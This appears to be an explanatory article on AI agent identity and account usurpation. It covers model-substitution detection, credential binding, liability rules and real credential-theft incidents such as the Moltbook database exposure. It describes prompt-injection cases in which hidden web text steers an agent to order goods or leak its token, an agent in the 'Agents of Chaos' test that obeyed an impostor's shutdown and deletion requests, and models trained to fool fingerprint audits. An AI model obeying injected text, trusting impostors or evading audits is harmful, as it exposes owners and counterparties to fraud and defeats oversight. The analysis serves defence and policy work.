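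If Quill's model runs on the developer's servers, Orchard and the supplier only send and receive text, so neither has a file to hash. The developer could publish the correct hash but answer requests with a cheaper model. Even with a copy of the file, the supplier could confirm its hash but not that this file produced last week's order. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their weights secret.

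A zero-knowledge proof could close this gap by letting the developer prove that weights with a published hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. But Cai and colleagues note that such proofs require much more computation for large models. Protected hardware is faster. The measured code could hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the signed report.

A hash can also be too strict a check. Providers often store weights as less exact numbers to save memory, which is called quantisation. This changes the file's hash, although the model may behave almost identically.

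### Detecting a substituted model

Without the weights, an auditor can only send requests and study the answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Real Money, Fake Models* to investigate "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send customers' requests. Of 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. They also warn that passing the test once doesn't show which model will answer later requests.

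The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but a provider can defeat this test with a system prompt that tells the model to give another name. A classifier trained on samples of the models' text works better, at least when the models are very different. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, but when they tried to tell each of four models from its quantised version, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

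More recent tests use more information. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that use a cheaper model for only some requests. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, which limits the test to models with open weights. The copy assigns each token *t* in an answer a surprisal *s*ₜ, which is higher the less likely the token was. It also gives the surprisal to expect at that point, *H*ₜ, and its variance, *σ*ₜ². The score for the whole answer is

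*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

A high *z* means the claimed model would rarely have written the answer. Honest providers also change settings that make all their answers more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers had classed these 26 endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short check. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the other three, where the substitute was an earlier version of the claimed model, the detection rates were 42%, 33% and 0%.

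Hidden system prompts change a genuine model's wording, which can cause false alarms in tests based on text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which tools a model chooses. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and repeats 20 such tasks 50 times each. It then compares the choices with those of a trusted copy. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. When system prompts were added to five unchanged models, it raised one false alarm in 15 trials, compared with ten and eight for two text-based tests. It is weaker at detecting partial substitution, and missed both of the substitutes tried when the genuine model answered half the requests.

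Auditors can observe more when a model runs as an agent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, ran 24 models as coding agents and recorded how the models checked their work, recovered from failures and handled tests that contradicted their instructions. When the model was one of the 24 on file, their method identified it correctly 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. In trials that included models not on file, which a real auditor may meet, the method correctly identified and accepted only 71% to 76% of the known models and mistook 12% to 15% of the unknown ones for known ones.

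A website can use similar evidence to identify the model behind a visiting agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a script recording browser agents' actions on a page could identify which of 14 models was in use, scoring up to 96% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. The paper presents this as a security risk because an attacker who knows the model can choose attacks that work on it.

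A model can also be trained to imitate another model's fingerprint, within limits. *AgentProv* describes a small model trained to copy a larger one's choices of tools. The small model passed the fingerprint check on tasks used in its training but failed on new ones, so an auditor should keep some tasks secret.

Even a perfect test of this kind would identify the model, not the agent. A thief's program connected to account 48213 would pass if it used the same language model as Quill. To notice the theft, the marketplace would have to compare the account's activity with Quill's record, such as its usual order sizes, delivery addresses and trading hours.

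### How many alarms would be real

Suppose the marketplace builds such a test. It catches 95% of usurped sessions, those in which someone without authority is using the account, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 5 of 10,000 sessions are usurped, these invented figures give the following average results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usurped | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Not usurped | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
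| Total | 104.7 | 9,895.3 | 10,000 |

The test raises about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are real. The chance that a flagged session is usurped is

P(usurped | flagged) = 4.75 / 104.7 ≈ 4.5%

The test is useful because a flagged session is about 90 times as likely to have been taken over as a session picked at random. But if the marketplace suspended every flagged account, about 95% of the suspended accounts would not have been taken over. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. The marketplace would do better to hold a flagged order and call Orchard.

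If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the chance would rise to about 82% for sessions that both tests flagged. Two tests that both react to large orders wouldn't be independent, because both could raise a false alarm about the same order if Orchard had a legitimate reason to stock up on jars before Christmas.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common substitution is. If half of a group of resellers were substituting models, about 99% of the alarms from a test with the same error rates would be correct.

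### A framework with four layers

Ramil and colleagues propose combining several of these bindings in what they call the ABCD framework:

- **A, algorithmic fingerprint:** a hash of the model's weights, with its architecture, version and configuration.
- **B, behavioural fingerprint:** measurements over a period, such as response times and how often the agent refuses requests.
- **C, cryptographic identity:** a DID and its keys.
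- **D, delegation:** a signed record of the agent's owner, what the agent may do and for how long.

Under this framework, Orchard would register a hash of Quill's model and its expected behaviour under Quill's DID. A verifier would compare the behaviour it observed with the registered values, check a signature and confirm that Orchard had permitted the order. The paper proves three theorems about these checks, but the theorems hold only if their assumptions do.

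The theorem about tampering concerns someone who secretly replaces the model. For each measurement *a*, the framework sets a tolerance *τ*ₐ and raises an alarm if

|observed(*a*) − baseline(*a*)| > *τ*ₐ

for at least one *a*. The theorem guarantees detection on the assumption that the new model pushes some measurement past its tolerance. In the paper's example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15 and a tolerance of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm, but 230 would not.

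Ramil and colleagues deny that this is circular. They compare the assumption to those behind digital signatures, whose security also depends on something unproven. The comparison is weak. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the standard signature schemes, but the paper doesn't test how often a replaced model would exceed the tolerances. Cai and colleagues' results with quantised models suggest that some replacements would be hard to notice. The theorem also sets no limit on false alarms. For example, a busy server could slow the bot to 280 milliseconds without any change of model.

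Under the impersonation theorem, an attacker who lacks an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures and that each identifier belongs to one agent. The theorem doesn't cover a thief who has copied Quill's key, so the behavioural layer has to detect the theft. The paper also calls this result "Sybil resistance", a term for protection against someone who creates many false identities. But it explains that the theorem doesn't prevent mass registration, which it expects fees to discourage. This is hard to reconcile with its threat model, in which attackers can register DIDs at negligible cost.

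The authorisation theorem concerns a wallet controlled by a program on a blockchain. The wallet carries out an action if and only if the ledger records the owner and an unexpired, unrevoked delegation that covers the action. This holds as long as fewer than a third of the computers that maintain the ledger are faulty or dishonest. The theorem applies only to actions that go through the wallet, so it wouldn't stop Quill from ordering jars on credit through the marketplace.

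In the example, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. To stop a trade, the owner therefore has to send the revocation within the first 44 blocks, or about nine minutes.

This worked example is the paper's only demonstration. The paper reports no experiments with real agents, and therefore no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

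Ramil and colleagues leave out protected hardware so that their framework can work on any machine, but this weakens the algorithmic layer. They criticise Huang and colleagues' framework, described earlier, for treating a model's hash as fixed information that an outside issuer vouches for. But they concede that nobody can recheck the hash in their own framework while the agent runs, because the weights stay secret. If Orchard's provider replaced Quill's model, the registered hash and version number would stay the same, and only the behavioural measurements could reveal the change. The framework could include attestation as an optional extra, to check the hash directly on machines that support it.

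### Tracing an agent to its owner

The credential that caps Quill's orders at €5,000 is a delegation, and agents can pass part of their authority on. Quill might start a helper agent and allow it to spend €1,000. A supplier that deals with the helper has to check every signature back to Orchard and confirm that no step widened the authority:

scope(helper) ⊆ scope(Quill) ⊆ scope(Orchard's grant)

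Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains with several steps. Even if the chain is valid, the supplier needs other evidence that the key at the top belongs to a real company, and a way to reach that company if something goes wrong.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is an early proposal to give an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and to attach information that others could look up. A user might want to see the system's safety certifications, while an investigator would want to know whom to contact after an incident. The paper compares this to aircraft records, which can concern one particular Boeing 747 or all aircraft of that type.

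Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop held that August. An agent would register with a third party, which would record the person or company responsible for it and issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. As with the licence plate described earlier, only the registry could link the identifier to the owner. "Pairwise" means, as in existing login systems, that each party receives a different identifier for the same agent. The glass supplier and the lid supplier would therefore see different identifiers for Quill, and couldn't combine their records to learn what Orchard was buying. They also couldn't warn each other about Quill's unpaid bills without the registry's help.

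The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, listing its models, owner and authority. The supplier could decide how much to check. For a small order, it might ignore identity or confirm only that an identifier exists. For an order of 40,000 jars, it might ask for proof of Quill's spending limit.

An agent may not present its identifier at all. A reader's comment at AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, objects that the design assumes agents will volunteer their credentials. The objection is a strong one because checks are optional, and the operators of the agents that most need tracing have the most reason to avoid registering them. A program without an identifier is also harder to spot than a car without a licence plate, because it may look like ordinary software or a human customer.

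Hadfield and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting stricter requirements for consequential acts, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Businesses that control access to these services would then refuse an agent without an identifier, whatever its owner wanted. This works only if the businesses check, and an agent could look for one that doesn't. The commenter would instead build identity into computer hardware. That could make credentials harder to copy, but a supplier that didn't ask for them would still accept orders from anyone.

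Even if the glass supplier required an identifier, a thief using Quill's credentials could present a genuine one. The registry would link it to Orchard, whose managers would know nothing about the jars.

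## What account usurpation is and whom it harms

Suppose Orchard discovers that a thief copied Quill's credentials and ordered the 40,000 jars. This is account usurpation, which has three conditions:

- Someone was entitled to control the identifier.
- Another party gained control of the identifier or its credentials without authority.
- Third parties still rely on the identifier.

Orchard was entitled to control account 48213, the thief had no permission to use it, and the supplier shipped the jars because it trusted the account. The theft depended on that trust. If the marketplace had closed the account a year earlier and every supplier had known, the password would have been useless to the thief.

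A thief can usurp a domain name, an endpoint or a DID as well as a login, though the usual security term, account takeover, suggests a login. Some thieves gain more control than others. A copied access token works only until it expires, but someone who can edit Quill's DID document can lock Orchard out.

### Similar cases

| Case | Example | Why it isn't usurpation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike account | A stranger opens an account called "Quill Purchasing" | Orchard still controls 48213 |
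| Prompt injection | Quill reads a web page with a hidden instruction to buy jars | The stranger steers Quill but never has its credentials |
| Mass creation of false identities | A stranger opens 5,000 accounts to post reviews | The accounts are new, so nobody has lost control of one |
| Authorised delegation | Orchard gives a contractor a token for placing orders | Orchard gave permission |
| Sale | Orchard sells 48213 to another firm | Orchard agreed to give up control |
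| Lawful seizure | A court orders the marketplace to transfer 48213 to a creditor | The court has the authority to order this |

Some of these acts still wrong someone. For example, a sale may break the marketplace's rules and mislead suppliers who trust the account's old reviews, but Orchard hasn't lost anything against its will.

A lookalike can also be a step towards usurpation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had no history with this person, it accepted the name as proof of identity and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The impostor could gain control of Chris's agent this way, although Chris's own Discord account was never at risk. The paper suggests giving agents their owner's permanent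 user ID, which an impostor can't copy by changing a display name.

Prompt injection is harder to separate from usurpation, because a stranger can use it to make Quill do much of what a thief would do. The difference matters when Orchard tries to stop the orders. Revoking a stolen token shuts out the thief, but replacing the token of an agent that follows hidden instructions achieves little, because the agent will use the new one in the same way. A stranger can also use injection to steal a token. Ganesan points out that agents read untrusted text as part of their work, start other programs that their safeguards don't monitor, and act faster than a person can check. If hidden text gets Quill to send its token to a stranger, the attack becomes usurpation once the stranger can use the token.

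Ramil and colleagues classify both the mass creation of identities and the use of someone else's credentials as "spoofing". Registration fees discourage mass creation, but they do nothing to stop a thief from taking over an existing account.

### Hard cases

If Orchard replaces Quill's language model, it usurps nothing, even if suppliers would have liked to know. An outside company that runs Quill and secretly substitutes a cheaper model may be breaking its contract, but it isn't usurping the identifier, because it already had permission to run software under Quill's credentials. An intruder who breaks into the server and swaps the model does usurp the identifier, even without copying Quill's key, because the intruder now decides what the key signs.

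Copies are harder to classify. Orchard can let thirty copies of Quill share a key. Otsuka and colleagues describe how someone could run hundreds of copies under one identity to gain extra votes or inflate a reputation score. An owner who does this cheats the other participants but is using its own identifier. Suppose a contractor keeps a copy of Quill, with its key, after the contract ends and uses it to buy jars. The contractor had permission when it gained control and merely failed to give up that control. It makes sense to count this as usurpation anyway, because Orchard and the supplier are in the same position as after a theft.

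A copy that Orchard itself forgot to shut down is a borderline case. If the copy is still Quill, Quill is disobeying its instructions. If it is a separate agent, it is using Quill's account without permission. Orchard can't expect much sympathy either way, because its own software placed the order from a server that Orchard should have checked.

One agent may also take over another's account. Suppose Orchard's returns agent finds Quill's API key in a shared file and orders jars with it. This meets all three conditions, even if the returns agent can't intend to steal, because the test is whether it had permission. Orchard is the victim, but it also owns the agent that used the key, so it has little excuse for refusing to pay the supplier. If a competitor's agent had used the key, Orchard could try to recover the money from the competitor. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent could present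 another agent's identity at any step in a chain of delegation, unless a credential works only inside one protected hardware environment.

A stranger who registers orchard.example after it lapses has a right to the domain and may use it for a blog. That right doesn't include authority to act as Orchard's purchasing agent, so taking over Quill's DID along with the domain is usurpation, even though the registrar did nothing wrong.

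The hardest case is an agent with no living owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of design fiction about this case, written as an Ethereum standard dated 2035. Its imagined agents pay for their own computing and keep trading after the owner dies, loses the keys, or turns out to be an online collective that has dissolved. The fictional standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and a registry of deaths triggers the transfer.

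Suppose someone finds such an agent and gives it new keys. If the owner has heirs, they are entitled to it, and the finder has usurped it. If nobody has a claim, the finder hasn't taken control from anyone. Hu and Fangting compare this second case to the law on wild animals, under which people acquire ownership by capture. Suppliers who think they are still dealing with the old owner may have a complaint about deception rather than usurpation.

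Hu and Fangting also imagine attackers who bribe witnesses to report that a living owner has died. The registry accepts the report, and the protocol transfers her agents to someone else. The software has worked as programmed, but the new controller has no authority, because the rules gave heirs a claim only after a real death.

Someone can be entitled to control an agent but unable to do so. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes an "accountability gap", in which nobody can identify a responsible party, from an "incapacitation gap", in which a known party can't change the running system. The paper gives the example of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the source of cryptocurrency. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. A thief who replaces all the keys to a blockchain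 agent could likewise leave its rightful owner unable to stop it, even though everyone knows whose agent it is.

### Who gets hurt

The supplier has shipped jars and may never get paid. It may have been worse off with a buyer using a stolen identifier than with an anonymous one, because it would probably have asked an anonymous buyer to pay in advance. Chan and colleagues note that training an agent to behave well doesn't assure other parties that a human will answer for its illegal acts. An identifier linked to a registered company is supposed to provide that assurance. After a theft, the identifier leads to a company that knew nothing about the order, and the supplier has no link to the thief.

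Orchard receives a bill, may lose access to its account, and has to show that it didn't place an order made with its own valid credentials. Poor records make this harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons why an organisation may know which agent was at fault but can't trace it to a responsible principal. The agent may use a shared account, it may serve several people without recording who requested each task, or the organisation's systems may not link it to an owner. If four employees and two agents share the login for 48213, Orchard can't easily prove that none of them ordered the jars.

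The thief also damages Quill's record. Two hundred good reviews helped persuade the supplier to ship on credit, and the unpaid bill will now appear beside them. Anyone judging Quill by its history will see its own conduct mixed with the thief's. The marketplace can separate the two only if it knows when the theft began, which may have been weeks before the suspicious order.

### When the penalty falls on the victim

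Penalties can make the harm worse. If the marketplace suspends 48213 and keeps Orchard's deposit, Orchard's legitimate orders stop, while the thief loses only a stolen account.

Leibo and colleagues list four purposes of sanctions against AI agents: to deter wrongdoing, satisfy people's wish for justice, remove a faulty agent, and reform an agent through feedback. After a theft, a sanction against 48213 serves none of them well, because it doesn't deter or punish the thief and Quill had no fault to correct. The suspension may still be necessary to prevent more orders, but it should work like freezing a lost bank card, with no forfeited deposit and no mark against the customer.

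A sanction can do more harm if many services act on it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that companies providing language models could check a registry of sanctioned agents before serving an agent. They also discuss a modern form of outlawry, the medieval practice of withdrawing a person's legal protection. Other agents would refuse to deal with an outlawed agent, and the rules might let them seize its assets without liability. If the marketplace mistakenly reported Quill for the jar order, Orchard could lose its language model, and strangers could then take its money without breaking the rules.

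### Identity friction

These proposals respond to a real problem, because agents lack what Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction". A person who cheats a supplier can't easily change their face, fingerprints and acquaintances. An agent can clone itself, much as business owners set up a "phoenix company" to keep trading without the old company's debts. Leibo and colleagues argue that any system of accountability has to artificially recreate the friction that biology and society provide for humans.

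They outline two ways to do this but don't present them as the only options. Their individualist architecture gives each agent its own permanent identity. Their relational architecture, inspired by Confucian ethics, identifies an agent by its place among others, such as its supervisor, peers and organisation.

| | Individualist | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| What the registrar checks | The operator's identity, the agent's code and perhaps a deposit | Who created the agent, who will supervise it and which organisation it belongs to |
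| Who faces a sanction | The agent, and its operator if anyone can find one | Mainly the agent, but also its supervisors, peers and organisation |
| What happens to a new agent from a sanctioned source | The registrar may refuse it or put it on probation | It needs another supervisor and organisation willing to accept the risk |

Both would make it harder to escape a penalty by cloning, but making new identities harder to get also makes theft more attractive. A fraudster who can easily get a new identity has little reason to steal one, but Quill's established identity becomes worth stealing if a new one requires a deposit, a background check and a year of probation. Leibo and colleagues recognise a related danger for humans, that poor people might sell AI agents the credentials that prove a person is human. They discuss making identities non-transferable as one remedy. That prevents an open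 sale, but a thief with a copy of Quill's private key can use the identity without transferring it.

The relational system would be harder for a thief to exploit if supervisors pay attention, because Quill's supervisor might notice an odd order even when its signature is valid. But a mistaken sanction also affects more agents. If the marketplace blames Quill for the jars, Orchard's other agents could face extra monitoring for something none of them did.

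After the theft, Orchard wants to give Quill new credentials while keeping its memory and customers. An agent trying to escape a sanction would want the same thing, so under both architectures, a registrar that blocks such agents may also block Quill.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would avoid the question of which AI did what by attributing every act to a legal entity. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court, like an ordinary company. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if the act carried the A-corp's digital certificate.

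Suppose Orchard sets up an A-corp for its packaging business:

1. Orchard registers the A-corp and its public key, and gives Quill the private "owner" key. Whoever has this key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
2. Quill issues its helpers tokens with narrower powers, such as a $100 spending limit.
3. When a helper places an order, the supplier checks its signature and its limit against the public registry.
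4. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the signatures back from the helper's token to the owner key, and from there to Orchard.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp would not have this defence. Arbel and colleagues reason that the AI systems inside an A-corp have no legal identity of their own, so the law recognises only the A-corp. If Quill gives broad powers to an AI that misuses them, the A-corp is bound and Quill has no legal recourse. They expect this harsh rule to make A-corps guard their keys.

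Read literally, the same rule would bind the A-corp to orders a thief signs with a stolen owner key. The thief's certificate is valid, the supplier has made the check the scheme requires, and Arbel and colleagues write that responsibility can follow "key possession and delegation". The thief could spend everything the A-corp has, but couldn't become its owner, because a change of ownership takes effect only when the registry records it.

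Other parts of the scheme suggest a less severe result. Arbel and colleagues want civil and criminal penalties for presenting fraudulent credentials, which could apply to a thief. They also describe how a company responds to a stolen laptop by revoking its token without affecting other employees' access. But even if the thief is punished, a court would still have to decide whether the supplier can collect for jars ordered before the revocation.

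The reason for denying A-corps a defence is also weaker in a case of theft. It is fair to hold an A-corp to the acts of an AI that it chose to trust, but it didn't choose the thief. A legislature could make an exception for stolen keys, but courts would then again have to find out who or what had used the key, which A-corps were supposed to make unnecessary. Dishonest owners could also claim that their key had been stolen whenever an agent made a bad deal. Ramil and colleagues list an owner's denial of responsibility for an agent's acts as a threat in its own right.

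### Who should bear the loss

If the police never find the thief, either Orchard or the supplier will be €10,000 worse off, unless the marketplace or an insurer pays.

The case against Orchard starts with its control of the key. Orchard decided where to store the key, how much Quill could spend and who had access. The supplier couldn't inspect any of this, but it checked everything it could see. If suppliers had to bear the loss from every stolen key, they might insist on a phone call before each order, and Orchard would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

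Orchard can answer that the supplier and the marketplace also had chances to prevent the fraud. The supplier could have questioned an unusually large order to a new address, and the marketplace could have required a second approval. Orchard may also have had less control than it seems. If Quill's developer let the agent read its own token, or the marketplace leaked the token from its logs, more care by Orchard's staff wouldn't have helped.

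*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic paper on agents that use platforms on behalf of account holders, proposes assigning responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. It suggests holding the platform responsible for negligent authentication, the company providing the agent for acts outside the agent's permission, and the account holder for deliberate or knowing misconduct, such as giving fraudulent instructions or overriding a required warning. An innocent Orchard therefore wouldn't bear the primary responsibility. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't produce a single correct liability rule.

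A calculation with invented numbers shows why the answer can depend on the size of the order. Without precautions, the chance of one fraudulent order in a year is 6%. For €200 a year, Orchard can protect the key with special hardware, which lowers the chance to 2%. For €150 a year, the supplier can phone Orchard about large orders, which halves the chance with or without the hardware. The table shows the expected yearly cost of fraud plus precautions.

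| Precautions | If the fraudulent order is worth €10,000 | If it is worth €40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €600 | €2,400 |
| Orchard's hardware | €400 | €1,000 |
| Supplier's phone calls | €450 | €1,350 |
| Both | €450 | €750 |

At €10,000, buying only the hardware is the cheapest option, and Orchard has a reason to buy it if Orchard bears the loss. At €40,000, both precautions are worthwhile, but a supplier that never bears the loss has no reason to make the phone call.

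### Existing rules

Payment law often divides such losses. Under Regulation E in the United States, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise the limit to $500, and consumers can lose more if they don't report fraudulent payments within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows them. The European Union's Payment Services Directive of 2015 limits losses before the customer reports the theft to €50, but removes the limit if the customer was grossly negligent. Both rules put most of the loss on the bank while giving customers a reason to report theft quickly.

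Regulation E may also treat theft and prompt injection differently. A payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that someone who gives an agent their login has authorised whatever it does, including purchases triggered by hidden text. The rule refers to a person, so it is unclear whether it applies to software.

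Orchard is a business, and American law treats businesses less generously than consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a company usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order if its bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank bears the loss if the company proves that the fraudster didn't get in through the company's staff, systems or another source under the company's control. Applied to Quill, this approach would make Orchard pay if the thief found the key in Orchard's files, but not if the thief took it from the marketplace's servers.

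The jar order was a contract, though, so rules on signatures may fit better. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* describes the history of commercial trust as a gradual separation of identity from the individual. A handwritten signature was the signer's own mark, whereas anyone with Quill's key can produce its digital signature. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person only if it was that person's act. Proof that a security procedure worked can serve as evidence of that. But if Orchard shows that a thief signed, the supplier will probably need another argument, such as negligence.

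The United Nations' 2001 model law on electronic signatures puts duties on both sides. The signer must take reasonable care of the signing key and promptly warn others if it may have leaked. The party relying on the signature must take reasonable steps to check it, including whether the certificate is still valid. A party that fails in its duties bears the legal consequences. These rules match the €40,000 column above, where both parties should take precautions, but they don't settle who bears the loss when both were careful and the thief still succeeded.

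### Registration with a bond

Making Orchard pay even without fault would close the gap, but *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that such strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registration system that would support such insurance. It has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
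- Standard registration makes the agent a legal object with defined attributes and gives those who register it legal protections, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money that someone guarantees in advance to cover claims, and an agreed procedure for disputes in a contract that both people and software can read.

Werbach expects the protections to attract voluntary registrations, which would give insurers the information they need to price policies without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration is enough, because some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity and a person injured by a stranger's agent never had a chance to check its registration.

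A registered identifier wouldn't stop a thief who had Quill's key, but a bond could reduce the supplier's loss. The bond would have to cover unauthorised orders, since one that paid only for Quill's own misconduct would leave the parties with the same argument. Its terms would also have to specify when payment is due. An automatic payout would compensate the supplier quickly, but it could reward a supplier who had conspired with the thief. If Quill had a €5,000 bond that covered theft, the supplier could recover half the price of the jars, and Orchard or its insurer would have to pursue the thief for that sum.

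## How agents' accounts and names have been taken over

The theft of Quill's credentials is invented, but thieves have taken real ones. Researchers have also found credentials in exposed databases, where any stranger could have taken them, and have attacked their own agents in tests. A theft is evidence that someone had both the means and a motive. An exposed database is evidence only that outsiders could have got in, and a laboratory test shows that an attack can work under the testers' conditions.

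The cases differ in what failed, which may be the place where a credential is stored, the agent that holds it, the channel the owner uses to give orders, the match between a person and an account, or the name itself.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It went viral in late January 2026, and its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that let them read and change every table in its database.

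Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosting service where each visitor's browser holds a public key and access rules in the database determine what that visitor can see. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key had an administrator's powers.

The tables contained 1.5 million API tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Each agent's entry included one token for posting in its name and another for claiming ownership of it. A stranger could have posted as any agent on the site, because these were bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Some of the private messages also contained OpenAI keys, which put other services at risk.

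Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast someone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person with a script. Many of the tokens therefore probably belonged to accounts created in bulk, which would have been of little use to a thief. Accounts with a reputation were worth more, but the site's "karma" scores were a doubtful guide to reputation. The sample entry that Wiz published is for an agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

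Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed the table of agents at 23:29, but Wiz then found that anyone could still edit any post, and later that more tables were open. Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

The only misuse of this access that Wiz describes is its own test, in which its researchers edited one post to prove that they could. They couldn't change it back because the repair had locked them out. Although 1.5 million tokens were within a stranger's reach, Wiz reports no takeover of an agent by anyone else. However, it doesn't say when the database first became open or describe any search of the logs for earlier visitors. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, and the news site 404 Media reported that it would let anyone take control of the agents.

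The edited post also suggests a way to steer agents without taking their tokens. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, so an intruder could have added hidden instructions to a popular post and influenced its readers through prompt injection.

### Tokens stolen from a chatbot

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens held by Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. The tokens gave access to many of those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google's threat analysts reported that the thieves spent about ten days copying data from hundreds of companies and searched the copies for more passwords and keys.

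The companies had authorised Drift to read their records, and Salesforce received tokens that it had issued for that purpose. A company could protect every employee's login and still have its data stolen, because the chatbot's owner stored a token that gave access to it. Orchard would face the same risk if an outside firm ran Quill and kept the token for account 48213 on its own servers.

### The trade in AI accounts

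Criminals also steal accounts with AI companies in order to use the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers this trade. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's analysts saw more buyers and sellers in 2026, and the average advertised price of an account more than doubled that year. SecurityBrief US reports that demand rose sharply for logins to the models Gemini and Claude and to the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Because prices rose even with more sellers, demand is probably growing faster than supply, although these are asking prices and buyers may have paid less.

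Many thieves use infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved logins. According to SecurityBrief US, some now also look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Google's analysts found an unprotected server on which one criminal system organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. In another case, an attacker using a coding chatbot and a group of agents took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials.

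ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of Google's findings, describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account using a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder switched on paid AI services there and built an AI system that drew on the company's own data. The company paid for the computing throughout. The intruder also created a new service account, a login meant for programs, and copied its key, so cancelling the GitHub token alone would still have left the intruder with a working credential.

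In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined a collection of stolen data that someone released on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login software. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that were still valid and dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one doesn't need the password or the code from the user's phone. The count covers technology companies in general as well as AI providers, because a Google or Microsoft token can open many services.

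Kirk also describes a software architect who found a $25,000 charge in April for usage he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Resellers offer access at 70% to 90% below the standard price, but some get that access by opening fake accounts and collecting free trial credits, which defrauds the AI company without taking over anyone's account.

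A thief can also steal an AI account without taking over an agent. A thief with Orchard's key to its language model could run up a large bill without Quill's suppliers noticing, but would need the marketplace token to order jars in Quill's name. A stolen login for a coding agent may give a thief both the account and control of the agent, if the agent already has access to the owner's source code.

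### Three weeks on METR's account

In March 2026, an agent disclosed to an attacker a key to the model account of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A researcher was running agents on a personal rented server and had put their dashboard on the web behind a Google login. A fault in the dashboard's code, which an AI had largely written, silently switched off the login check, and the server stayed open to the public for several days. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents.

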